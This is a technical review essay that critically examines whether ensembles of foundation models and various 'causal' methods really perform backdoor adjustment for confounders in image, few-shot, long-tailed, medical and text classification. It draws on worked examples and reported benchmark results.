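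The same mechanism leaves a fine-tuned model ignoring a dog's body, because the model stops learning once its predictions are confident. But here it doesn't require rare classes, a foundation model or a common cause of image and label. It also weakens the inference from the heatmaps of OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast between head and body to different pre-training data, but the two models also began pre-training from different random weights. Separating the two causes would require pre-training twice on the same data, from different random weights, and comparing the heatmaps.

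Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. On CIFAR-100, the single network kept between 40 and 84 per cent of the ensemble's gain, depending on the architecture. A single network can therefore learn more of the features than it does from ordinary labels. Chen and colleagues don't try distillation, which might reduce the number of passes their method needs per image from three to one.

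### When both models are wrong and the average is right

A model has less evidence when the head is hidden, but other features can mislead it. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) studies ensembles of models that rely on misleading features. In its example, the training pictures show camels with brown fur on sand, cows with dotted fur on grass, and black dogs on a floor. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass.

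| Scores | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong in different ways, so averaging their outputs reduces each error but keeps the evidence from the shape, which both models use. If both had relied on the background, they would both have given 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the averaged prediction would still have been "cow".

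WiSE-FT averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues tested it on five variants of ImageNet, including drawings and unusually hard photographs, and counted the pictures that the two original models both got wrong but the averaged model got right. To allow for chance, they subtracted the pictures that both models got right but the averaged model got wrong, about 0.5 per cent of each dataset. The remaining share was larger than the averaged model's accuracy gain over the better original model on ImageNet-R (1.1 points) and ImageNet-A (2.4 points). This is possible because the averaged model also got some pictures wrong that one of the original models had classified correctly.

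#### Features as votes

Their mathematical model makes the argument exact, using three classes and two kinds of feature. In effect, an invariant feature always supports the true class. A spurious feature does so in training, but at test time it switches, with probability p, to a class drawn at random from all three. It therefore supports each wrong class with probability p/3. Spurious features switch independently of one another.

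Take a network with two invariant and three spurious features. It fails if all three spurious features choose the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two choose one wrong class and the third chooses the other, the vote is tied at two each, and the network fails half the time. The probability of such a tie is 6(p/3)³. The total error is

2(p/3)³ + ½ · 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27,

or 13.5 per cent at p = 0.9. An ensemble of two such networks with no features in common has four invariant and six spurious votes, and its error is

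2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729,

or 2.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues' simulation agrees, with accuracies of 86.6 and 97.4 per cent. (Their printed formula for the single network has an error of p³/9, which covers only the ties and disagrees with the simulation.)

Their main proposition extends this to any number of features. A network with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features has a test accuracy of F(t), where F is an increasing function that depends on p and

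t = [(1 − p)n_s + n_v] / √n_s.

For two networks with the same numbers of features, their formula for the ensemble amounts to multiplying t by √(2/(1 + s)), where s is the proportion of spurious features the networks share. The factor is 1.41 when they share none, 1.15 when they share half, and 1 when they share all, in which case averaging doesn't help.

#### Thirty-two colour patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 colour patches. In training, each patch has a colour that identifies the digit. In the test set, the link between each patch's colour and the digit fails with probability p. A companion set, SingleColorMNIST, gives all 32 patches the same colour, so it has only one misleading cue. The networks differed only in their random initialisation. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

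| Networks averaged | 32 cues, p = 0.7 | 32 cues, p = 0.9 | One cue, p = 0.7 | One cue, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.66 | 26.74 | 37.40 | 19.32 |
| 2 | 78.88 | 29.89 | 37.32 | 19.18 |
| 16 | 86.76 | 34.47 | 37.35 | 19.24 |

With 32 cues, each network relied on a different subset of the patches, and averaging the networks spread the reliance over more patches. Averaging even 16 networks gave no improvement when there was only one cue.

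Averaging raised accuracy in this experiment without removing any spurious correlation. Each network kept its own links between colours and digits, but the links failed on different pictures for different networks. An average of fine-tuned foundation models could improve in the same way, so better accuracy on unfamiliar pictures doesn't show that averaging has blocked a backdoor path.

### Confident models dominate the average

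The dilution works only if the models have similar influence. This is a problem for WiSE-FT because the fine-tuned CLIP is far too confident on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet-A, it was right 37 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was above 70 per cent. In the mathematical model with p = 0.9, scaling up both layers of one network by a factor of more than √5 lowers the accuracy of the weight average by more than 3.4 points.

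Lin and colleagues' remedy, BANG, adds two techniques to fine-tuning and then averages the weights as before. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to a value such as 0.8, and Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. Average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants rose from 63.0 to 64.9 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed, from 81.7 to 81.6. Both techniques also improve the fine-tuned model itself, so Lin and colleagues tried shrinking the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model by a constant factor. This came close to BANG's result, which suggests that overconfidence was the main problem.

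Differences in confidence could also distort the average of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. These differences are probably smaller than in WiSE-FT, because all three models are fine-tuned the same way and reach similar accuracies, but Chen and colleagues don't report how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

### Combining copies of one foundation model

If C stands for what a foundation model has captured, several fine-tuned copies of CLIP have the same value of C. Averaging them does not adjust for C, so any gain must come from something else.

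Most of the evidence on such copies comes from averaging their weights instead of their outputs. The averaged model needs only one pass per image, but the models being averaged must start from the same pre-trained network. Lin and colleagues note that averaging the weights of networks with separate random starts often gives results close to guessing. This rules out averaging the weights of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP with one another.

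When weight averaging is possible, it often does better than output averaging on unfamiliar data. In Lin and colleagues' model, this is because a feature learned by both networks counts four times as much as a feature learned by only one under weight averaging, but only twice as much under output averaging. The extra emphasis on shared features helps if the networks share more of the reliable features than of the misleading ones.

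Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied weight averaging to language models. They fine-tuned three open models on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones raised the score from 5.84 to 5.96 for Llama-3-8B, from 6.81 to 7.10 for Qwen2-7B and from 6.59 to 6.83 for Gemma-2-9B. Averaging therefore improved instruction following, the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

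Hao and colleagues explain this through bias and variance in linear regression. The original model has a bias because it lacks what is specific to the new task, while the fine-tuned model has a variance because it has fitted noise. In a simplified version, where the two errors are uncorrelated and fine-tuning removes all the bias, a mixture with weight τ on the fine-tuned model has an error of

(1 − τ)²b² + τ²v,

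where b² is the original model's squared bias and v is the fine-tuned model's variance. If both equal 1, each model alone has an error of 1, but an equal mixture has an error of 0.5. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that variance explains ensembles of image classifiers. Their networks had almost identical test accuracies, and they point out that reducing variance can lower the loss without correcting any classifications. The non-causal explanations thus disagree about the mechanism, but neither involves a confounder.

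#### Model soups on the long-tailed benchmarks

*LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison because it uses the same long-tailed datasets and the same size of CLIP model. An ordinary "model soup" averages the weights of several copies of a model, each fine-tuned on the full dataset with different seeds and settings. LT-Soups instead fine-tunes each copy on a subset of the data. The first subset has equal class sizes, and the maximum ratio of the largest class to the smallest doubles with each later subset. After averaging the weights, LT-Soups retrains the classifier on the full dataset. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent.

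| | ImageNet-LT | Places365-LT | iNaturalist2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning, one copy | 73.9 | 46.6 | 76.1 |
| CLIP, ordinary soup | 76.0 | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| CLIP, LT-Soups | 77.4 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| CLIP, LIFT, one copy | 77.0 | 51.5 | 79.1 |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, average of outputs | 79.57 | 53.01 | 82.01 |

The ordinary soup gained 2.1 points on ImageNet-LT and 2.8 on Places365-LT without changing the foundation model. Chen and colleagues' average gained 2.5 points over CLIP alone on ImageNet-LT, so ensembling can produce a similar gain without varying C. However, the soup started from a weaker model, because full fine-tuning damages the tail classes, so it had more errors to correct.

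Combining models may help less when fine-tuning is light. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used low-rank matrices (LoRA) instead of full fine-tuning in their procedure, the merged model and a single LoRA model scored within 0.1 points of each other on TinyImageNet-LT, a smaller long-tailed dataset. AdaptFormer also trains only small added modules, so models trained from three seeds might be too similar for combining them to help. But the LoRA experiment was a single run on one dataset, and it averaged the models' weights. Combining their outputs could give a different result.

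Output averaging also provides some evidence. When Shi and colleagues averaged a single model's outputs over five crops of each test image, with a single value of C, they got about half of the three-model average's gain over LIFT. The other half could come from the adjustment, from the greater variety of three models, or from OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP being better models for some classes.

### Unequal gains between groups

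Ordinary ensembles can also help some groups more than others. Schweighofer and colleagues found this with ensembles of ten networks for faces and chest X-rays. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member at telling older people from younger ones. But the difference in how often men and women got the positive answer was also 2.2 percentage points larger with the ensemble. In other tasks the difference between groups stayed the same or shrank.

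Averaging networks probably helps some groups more than others because the networks disagree more about some groups. Averaging can change a prediction only where the networks differ, so groups with more disagreement have more to gain. The group that benefited was often the one that already did better.

Models trained on five or ten pictures of a class may well disagree about it more often than models trained on several hundred. This alone could explain why averaging three models helped D-Few more than D-Many on ImageNet-LT. Readers could check this against disagreement rates for each group, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

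### When models share their errors

Averaging helps less when the models fail on the same pictures. Suppose three models each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90 pictures. If half of each model's errors fall on the same ten pictures and the rest are independent, the majority is right on about 87. If all three fail on the same 20 pictures, the majority is right on 80, the same as a single model.

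Chen and colleagues compared their models' accuracies class by class, but this doesn't show how much the errors overlap. Two models that each recognise 70 per cent of dogs may miss the same dogs or different ones.

CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP each misclassify about 22.7 per cent of the ImageNet-LT test pictures. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would misclassify about 13 per cent, but averaging their probabilities still misclassifies 20.4 per cent. If each error either affects all three models or is independent, about 20 of each model's 23 errors per 100 pictures would have to be shared by all three. This figure is only approximate, because averaging probabilities is not the same as voting and some pictures are harder or more ambiguous than others. It still suggests that the models mostly misclassify the same pictures, which limits the possible gain under either explanation.

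### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three experiments would help show where the gain comes from. Chen and colleagues' paper omits the first two and includes only parts of the third.

| Comparison | Expected if the adjustment matters | Expected if ensembling is enough | In Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds of CLIP against CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | Little gain from seeds | Gain from seeds, more from varied models | No |
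| Weights from an estimated P(c) against equal weights | P(c) gives the best weights | Accuracy, confidence and overlap give the best weights | Equal weights only |
| Models chosen for different visible parts | More gain when a part is hidden | The same, if the models differ in the parts they use | A few pictures |

#### Seeds against foundation models

The cleanest design would fine-tune each of the three foundation models with three seeds. The nine resulting models can be grouped into three sets of three that share a foundation model and 27 sets of three that include one model from each foundation model. At the speed Shi and colleagues measured, training all nine on ImageNet-LT would take about four hours.

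If three seeds of CLIP gained as much as three foundation models, varying C would be unnecessary, and the causal explanation would lose its main support. A small gain from the seeds, however, would not establish confounding, because the theories of Lin and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li also imply that models with more varied features make better ensembles. MetaCLIP is the strongest of the three foundation models on ImageNet-LT, so the comparison should also measure each set's gain against the mean of its own members.

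#### Estimated weights against equal weights

To estimate P(c), annotators could record which parts are visible in a large sample of photographs. Suppose that, of the photographs showing a single part, 60 per cent show the head and 40 per cent show the body. On a causal reading, a model that represents bodies should get a weight of 0.4 even if it is inaccurate. Someone who only wants good predictions would give an inaccurate model less weight.

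Equal weights can be a poor choice. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues replaced the unequal weights in LT-Soups with equal ones, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 74.7 per cent on iNaturalist2018, though it hardly changed on TinyImageNet-LT (78.6 to 78.5). They had chosen the unequal weights on validation data, giving more weight to copies trained on more images when the task was far from CLIP's pre-training. They did this to improve prediction, and the weights had nothing to do with how common a factor is in the world.

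The causal explanation would gain support if weights from an estimated P(c) lost less accuracy than weights tuned for accuracy when the mix of visible parts changed between training and test. Comparing them on the usual balanced test sets would be less useful, because adjustment may not improve prediction when that mix stays the same.

#### Models chosen for different parts

The third experiment would measure how far each model relies on heads and on bodies by covering each part in several hundred pictures. It could then compare pairs of models that rely on different parts with equally accurate pairs that rely on the same part, scoring them separately on pictures with everything visible, the head hidden, and the body hidden. If the gain were just as large on fully visible pictures as on those with a part hidden, partial features would not be its main source.

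Chen and colleagues did not select models by the parts they use, and their ablation gave no sign that models with contrasting heatmaps make a better pair. Even a clear positive result from this experiment would show only that partial features matter, not that they are confounders, because multi-view theory also implies that models with different features help most when a feature is missing.

### What the causal graph adds

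Chen and colleagues can reasonably reply that "use an ensemble" doesn't specify which models to combine. Their graph traces partial features to the imbalance in pre-training (D → C), which is a reason to combine models with different pre-training data instead of several seeds of one model, and to correct each model for the class frequencies in the fine-tuning data first. The evidence so far is compatible with this advice. Their average beats LT-Soups by 1.3 to 3.8 points on the three benchmarks, although LT-Soups merges up to 16 copies of CLIP. Merging copies with light fine-tuning gained nothing.

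However, the advice depends only on the arrow from D to C, not on the disputed arrow from C to the images, which the backdoor path requires. Someone who had read only Allen-Zhu and Li, or only Lin and colleagues, would also look for models that have learned different features, and different pre-training data would be an obvious place to start.

The link between pre-training data and partial features could still lead to a more specific prediction than "variety helps". If the link is real, adding MetaCLIP to CLIP should help most with classes that were rare in CLIP's pre-training data and common in MetaCLIP's. Chen and colleagues have already estimated how often the Places365-LT classes appear in all three models' pre-training data, so they could check this without training anything new.

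## Other ways to divide pre-trained knowledge into strata

Chen and colleagues needed several foundation models because each one supplied only one stratum. Five years earlier, in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020), Yue, Zhang and colleagues also treated pre-trained knowledge as a confounder, but they looked for the strata inside one network.

### Lions, dogs and yellow grass

In few-shot learning, a pre-trained network must recognise new classes from a support set of very few labelled pictures, often one or five per class. The test pictures are called queries. In Yue and colleagues' example, most of the support pictures of dogs show yellow grass. The lions in the query pictures also stand on yellow grass, and the model misclassifies them as dogs. The network already has reliable features for grass and colour but has never learned to tell lions from dogs, so the new classifier relies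 on the grass.

If pre-trained knowledge causes this mistake, a stronger network might make it worse. Yue and colleagues compared a small network, ResNet-10, with a larger one, WRN-28-10. After fine-tuning, the larger network was more accurate on average but less accurate on queries that looked unlike the support images of their class, judging by the pre-trained classifier's scores. With SIB, a meta-learning method in which a model is trained on many small tasks before the real one, the larger network was more accurate on the dissimilar queries too, so the harm depends on how the network adapts.

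Their causal graph has four variables: the pre-trained knowledge D, the feature vector X, a simplified representation C of those features, and the prediction Y. The arrows are D → X, D → C, X → C, X → Y and C → Y. This opens the backdoor path X ← D → C → Y. Because X stands for features and not for the photograph, the arrow from pre-training to X is plausible, which it was not in Chen and colleagues' graph. Once x and d are known, C has a fixed value g(x, d), and the backdoor formula becomes

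P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | X = x, D = d, C = g(x, d)) P(D = d).

A single network has only one value of D, and a constant cannot make two variables correlate. To get the sum in the backdoor adjustment, Yue and colleagues have to treat parts of the network's knowledge as if they were alternative values of D.

They also argue that the bias fades as the support set grows, and report that accuracy on a five-class task rises from 79 per cent with five pictures per class to 95 per cent with 550. They explain that, with many pictures, the identity of each training picture becomes an instrumental variable, which influences X and is connected to Y only through X. But more data would not remove confounding like that in Pearl's farming example, so a bias that shrinks looks more like an accident of sampling. If half of all dog pictures had yellow grass, five random ones would include at least four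 with yellow grass 19 per cent of the time, but a similar proportion among 550 would be almost impossible.

### Three ways to divide one network

The first adjustment divides the feature vector. ResNet-10 produces 512 features, which Yue and colleagues cut into n = 8 groups of 64: features 1 to 64, 65 to 128 and so on. Within each group they ignore features whose size is below 0.001. A classifier then makes a prediction from each group, and the adjustment averages the predictions:

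P(Y | do(X = x)) = (1/n) Σ_i P(Y | [x]_i),

where [x]_i is the active part of group i. Suppose yellow grass dominates two of the eight groups, which give "lion" a probability of 0.1, while the other six give it 0.7. The average is 0.55. No group can contribute more than an eighth of the total, so the grass cannot outvote everything else.

That protection is useful, but it doesn't make the groups strata. A stratum contains only some of the cases, whereas every picture has all 512 features, so the groups divide the description of each picture rather than the collection of pictures. Their boundaries also depend on the arbitrary order in which the network stores its features. Shuffling that order would change all eight "values" of D without changing the pre-trained knowledge, and it could scatter the grass features across every group.

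The second adjustment uses the m classes from pre-training, 64 of them in the miniImageNet benchmark. For class a_i, it multiplies the average feature vector x̄_i by the probability that the pre-trained classifier gives that class for the current picture. It then attaches the result to x (written ⊕):

P(Y | do(X = x)) = (1/m) Σ_i P(Y | x ⊕ P(a_i | x) x̄_i).

Computing this directly would require m predictions per picture. Yue and colleagues therefore move the average inside the classifier:

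P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ P(Y | x ⊕ (1/m) Σ_i P(a_i | x) x̄_i).

For a linear classifier, this shortcut amounts to averaging the logits, so it gives the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the arithmetic mean. Researchers call it the normalised weighted geometric mean, and later methods also use it to average over many strata.

The shortcut also shows how little effect the equal weights have. The factor 1/m is the same for every picture and every class, so it only changes the scale of the added vector. The mixture of classes comes from P(a_i | x). If the network gives a picture of a lion a 60 per cent probability of being a wolf, the added vector leans towards the average wolf. The effective weights therefore depend on the picture, as P(c | x) does in the ordinary conditional probability. The formula permits this because C may depend on x, but the uniform P(D) no longer provides the adjustment.

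The combined version applies both divisions. Each of the n classifiers receives one group of the picture's features together with the same group from the averaged class vectors:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i P(Y | [x]_i ⊕ (1/m) Σ_j [P(a_j | x) x̄_j]_i).

### What the adjustments gained in 2020

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier on ResNet-10, averaged over 2,000 five-class tasks from miniImageNet. The 95 per cent confidence intervals all extend less than half a point on either side.

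| Adjustment | One picture per class | Five pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.26 | 76.38 |
| By feature group | 57.37 | 76.84 |
| By pre-training class | 59.45 | 77.23 |
| Combined | 60.13 | 77.97 |

The combined adjustment improved the accuracy of fine-tuning by an average of 3.58 percentage points with one image per class and 1.15 with five, across three kinds of classifier, two networks and two datasets. It also improved all five meta-learning methods Yue and colleagues tested. Adding it to SIB, the strongest of them, raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 71.31 to 73.51 per cent with one image and from 81.73 to 83.21 per cent with five. Both were the best published results at the time. When the queries were images of bird species from a different dataset, the linear classifier on ResNet-10 gained 2.9 points with one image and 1.8 with five.

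These gains are consistent, but they don't show that the classifier stopped relying on grass. Yue and colleagues tested this more directly by using heatmaps to calculate how much of the most strongly highlighted area lay inside the box around the object. For the linear classifier, the figure rose from 25.22 to 26.67 per cent with one picture per class and from 29.02 to 29.85 per cent with five, so most of the highlighted area still lay outside the box. They also didn't compare their method with an ordinary ensemble of classifiers trained on the same features, which might have produced part of the gain.

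### Momentum as the confounder

Hanwang Zhang, one of Yue's co-authors, also worked on two causal methods for long-tailed data, and each has a different confounder. Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, chose momentum, the running average of past updates:

v_t = μ v_{t−1} + g_t, θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η v_t.

Here g_t is the current gradient, θ_t the weights, η the step size and μ the fraction of the old average kept at each step. On long-tailed data, most gradients come from head classes. Suppose class A produces the gradient (1, 1) and class B produces (−1, 1). With 50 examples of each, the mean is (0, 1), which suits both classes. With 99 of A and one of B, it is (0.98, 1), which is almost exactly A's gradient. Tang and colleagues argue that momentum therefore pushes all features towards a "head direction". In their graph, momentum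 M influences both the features X and their component D along this direction, which creates the backdoor path X ← M → D → Y.

The backdoor formula would sum over every possible momentum, of which there are infinitely many, while a training run has only one history. Tang and colleagues replace the sum with an average over K groups of features. The score for class i is

(τ/K) Σ_k (w_i^k · x^k) / [(‖w_i^k‖ + γ) ‖x^k‖],

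where x^k and w_i^k are the features and classifier weights in group k, and τ and γ are constants. On ImageNet-LT they set K = 2, so an infinite sum over momentum becomes an average over two halves of the feature vector. At prediction time, a separate step subtracts the part of the score that comes from the head direction.

| ImageNet-LT accuracy, per cent | All classes | Fewer than 20 training images |
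|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 45.0 | 8.9 |
| Cosine classifier | 47.6 | 14.0 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 48.6 | 14.7 |
| Backdoor adjustment and subtraction | 51.8 | 31.6 |

The backdoor step adds 3.6 points overall. A cosine classifier, which also divides by the lengths of the vectors but uses no groups, adds 2.6. Most of the improvement on rare classes comes from the subtraction, which is not a backdoor adjustment.

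Tang and colleagues did at least manipulate their confounder, momentum, by training with different values of μ. Accuracy on rare classes was more sensitive to μ than accuracy on common ones, which is evidence that momentum matters. But in their example the mean gradient is already skewed, so training without momentum would drift the same way. There is also nothing connecting either half of the feature vector to a particular history of momentum.

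### The domain as the confounder

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Empirical Risk Minimization for Unbiased Long-tailed Classification*, chose the domain S, which is 1 for a long-tailed collection of pictures and 0 for a balanced one. The domain influences which pictures appear, and a model's predictions follow the class frequencies of the domain it learned from. The adjustment therefore averages over two domains:

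P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, S = 1) P(S = 1) + P(y | x, S = 0) P(S = 0).

They assume that the two domains are equally probable, and they acknowledge in a footnote that S could take infinitely many values.

Only the long-tailed domain has data. For the balanced one, a second model, corrected for class frequency, supplies predicted labels in place of real ones. Their method, xERM, then trains a final model on both kinds of label. The real label gets the weight

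w = ℓ₁^γ / (ℓ₁^γ + ℓ₀^γ),

and the predicted label gets 1 − w, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the cross-entropy losses of the long-tailed and balanced models on that picture. If the long-tailed model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and the balanced model gives it 0.5, then with γ = 2 the real label gets a weight of 0.84. The weights stand in for the inverse of P(S | x), which the derivation calls for but nobody can observe.

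On ImageNet-LT, xERM raised the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' model from 51.8 to 54.1 per cent. On imbalanced test data, in which the largest class had 50 times as many pictures as the smallest, ordinary training scored 67.7 per cent and Tang and colleagues' model 63.0, so that model had improved on rare classes by doing worse on common ones. xERM matched ordinary training at 67.7. When Zhu, Niu and colleagues replaced w with a constant, which turns the method into ordinary knowledge distillation, it still beat plain training but did clearly worse than xERM. The choice of weights therefore matters, whether or not they estimate P(S | x) well.

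To compare the features alone, they also froze each trained network and fitted a new classifier on balanced data. Ordinary training and Tang and colleagues' method both scored 56.5 per cent on ImageNet, while two versions of xERM scored 58.9 and 60.2. If momentum had distorted the features and the adjustment had repaired them, Tang and colleagues' network should have scored higher than the ordinary one.

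Momentum, the domain and the incomplete semantic factor are three proposed confounders for the same benchmark. Each proposal came with higher accuracy, so higher accuracy is not evidence for one over the others.

### Learned confounder dictionaries

Work that combines images with language often represents an unrecorded confounder by a "dictionary", a list of vectors that each serve as one stratum. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) used the word vectors of 80 visual concepts, and *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) uses a network's internal features averaged over each category of object. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021) openly treats such entries as substitutes, because nobody can fully control for an unobserved confounder. The substitutes in *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) are hard to defend. The four entries are the question itself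 and its parts about the subject, the action and the object. Because the question is also the input X, no other question could occur in the same stratum, which violates positivity.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Causal Inference*, give a detailed recent example. Their model receives a medical image V and a question Q and produces an answer A. If chest X-rays in the training data often go with pneumonia, the model may learn to answer "pneumonia" from a general cloudiness or from the wording of the question. The adjustment is meant to average over visual and textual confounders:

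P(A | do(V, Q)) ≈ Σ Σ P(A | V, Q, c_v, c_q) P(c_v) P(c_q).

For the visual entries, Xu and colleagues extract features from medically significant regions of the training images and sort them into 64 clusters. During training, the nearest cluster centre moves slightly towards each new region. For the text entries, they take the most frequent medical terms, such as organs and symptoms, and encode them with a CLIP-type model trained on biomedical material. The geometric-mean shortcut then lets them feed the model one average entry instead of making a prediction for every entry.

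The weights in that average come from attention. Leaving out the learned matrices, the visual average is

E[c_v] = Σ_k a_k(V) c_k,

where a_k(V) grows with the similarity between entry k and the current image. Xu and colleagues describe these weights as estimates of P(c), but they change with every image. Suppose cloudy lungs make up 20 per cent of all regions and an image full of them gives that entry an attention weight of 0.9. Backdoor adjustment calls for 0.2, but the model uses 0.9, so its weights behave like P(c | x).

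Their ablation tests whether the dictionary's content matters. Every row of the table appears to include the full system's second module, which is based on an instrumental variable. The figures are percentage accuracy on three medical datasets.

| Dictionary | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Random entries | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |
| Text entries only | 81.4 | 85.5 | 63.6 |
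| Visual entries only | 81.8 | 86.4 | 64.9 |
| Visual and text entries | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |

The real dictionary adds 1.1, 3.4 and 5.3 points compared with no dictionary. It beats the random dictionary by more, 5 to 7 points, partly because the noise from random entries makes results worse than with no dictionary.

The entries therefore carry information that helps the model answer, but this doesn't show that they describe a common cause. A correct answer depends largely on organs, symptoms and abnormal regions, so a lookup table of medical features could help even if the data contained no confounding. A stricter control would keep the same entries but weight them by their overall frequency, or build the dictionary from a known nuisance variable such as the type of scanner.

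Xu and colleagues also tested the full system on SLAKE-CP, a version of SLAKE in which answer frequencies differ between training and test. It scored 52.9 per cent, compared with 49.2 for the best competitor. A real adjustment should help most in this setting, but they ran no ablation there, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the dictionary.

### Cross-attention as backdoor adjustment

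In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that cross-attention, in which one set of vectors gathers information from another, performs backdoor adjustment by itself. Their method, Cauvis, adds learned prompts to a frozen image network, DINOv2, and is trained to detect vehicles and people in clear daytime street scenes. The tests also include scenes with fog, rain and darkness.

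The derivation has three steps:

1. Decompose the matrix of attention weights as A = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure the strength of each pattern in A.
2. Assume that causal features produce the k largest singular values and spurious features the rest, and that training drives the rest to zero.
3. Identify what remains, σ₁u₁ + … + σ_k u_k, with the backdoor sum Σ_z f(X, z) P(z), where u_i is the i-th column of U and plays the part of f(X, z_i).

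The third step requires treating σ_i as P(z_i), but singular values are not probabilities and need not sum to 1. If an image has two patches and each attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and its singular values are 1 and 1, which sum to 2. If each patch attends equally to both, every entry of A is 0.5 and the singular values are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. The singular values also depend on the image, whereas P(z) must not.

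The sum also wrongly runs over the causal directions instead of the values of the confounder, and it leaves out the confounding directions. A related method, *Disentangle and Remerge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), likewise splits the loss through which a detector learns from CLIP into four terms and drops the one it identifies with the confounder. Deleting a misleading component may be sensible, but backdoor adjustment requires averaging over the confounder's values.

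The algebra also contains a slip, because multiplying A by V gives a matrix whose columns are σ₁u₁, σ₂u₂ and so on, not the sum of those columns. In any case, an attention layer multiplies A by learned value vectors, not by V. Li, Xu and colleagues call the final equality an ideal, which holds only if the learned representation matches the causal features perfectly.

Their own experiment casts doubt on the second step. When they raised the share of white trucks in the training data from 75 to 90 per cent, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 per cent on test data with the same bias and fell by 21 per cent on test data without it. If a detector relies so heavily on colour, some of its strongest patterns probably encode colour, and the method would preserve them.

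Cauvis works well as a detector. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 60.7 across the five weather conditions, against 34.2 for the same detector with its original image network. But frozen DINOv2 without the prompts reached 57.5, and an existing prompt method with no causal derivation reached 59.7.

### Comparison of the strata

| | What stands for the confounder | Source of P(c) | Evidence of a real common cause | Extra cost |
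|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Feature groups, pre-training classes | Equal by assumption | None for the strata | A small classifier per group |
| Tang and colleagues | Feature groups, in place of momentum | Equal by assumption | Momentum affects rare classes, but has no link to the groups | Almost none |
| Zhu, Niu and colleagues | Long-tailed and balanced domains | Equal by assumption | One domain has data, a model imagines the other | Up to two extra models in training |
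| Xu and colleagues | Clusters of image regions, medical terms | Attention, which varies with the input | Entries are informative, cause untested | Dictionary and attention layers |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Directions in an attention matrix | Singular values, which vary with the input | None | Prompts and adapters in every layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Three foundation models | Equal by assumption | Models use different parts in a few pictures | Three passes per image |

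Dividing a single network takes far less compute than running three, but it follows the adjustment formula less closely because both halves of the feature vector come from the same training run. Three separately trained models at least differ in what they learned. The domains of xERM come closest to real strata, since anyone can check which domain a dataset belongs to from its class counts.

None of the six teams could measure P(c), because their training data do not label each case's stratum. A recorded variable, such as the hospital that supplied a scan, would provide both the strata and their frequencies.

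## Backdoor adjustment when the confounder is recorded

In text classification, the confounder is often a recorded fact about each document, such as the author's gender or the hospital that supplied a medical note. Researchers can therefore test the backdoor formula on such data without first guessing what the strata are.

### Training with the confounder, predicting without it

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, predicted from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. Gender influences which words people use. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data happen to be men, a classifier may treat "makeup" as a sign of Los Angeles and do badly once the link between gender and city changes. Let x be the words, y the city and z the gender, which the developer knows for the training users but not for new ones.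 The method has two steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression for p(y | x, z), with both the words and z as inputs, and count how common each value of z is.
2. For a new user, make one prediction for each value of z and average them: Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z).

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use linear regression to show what goes wrong without z. Suppose that

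y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε and z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ,

where ε and τ are errors. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x a coefficient of β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term, called omitted variable bias, multiplies the confounder's link to the label by its link to the word. For "makeup", β₁ may be close to zero, so nearly the whole coefficient would be bias. Including z in the regression removes it.

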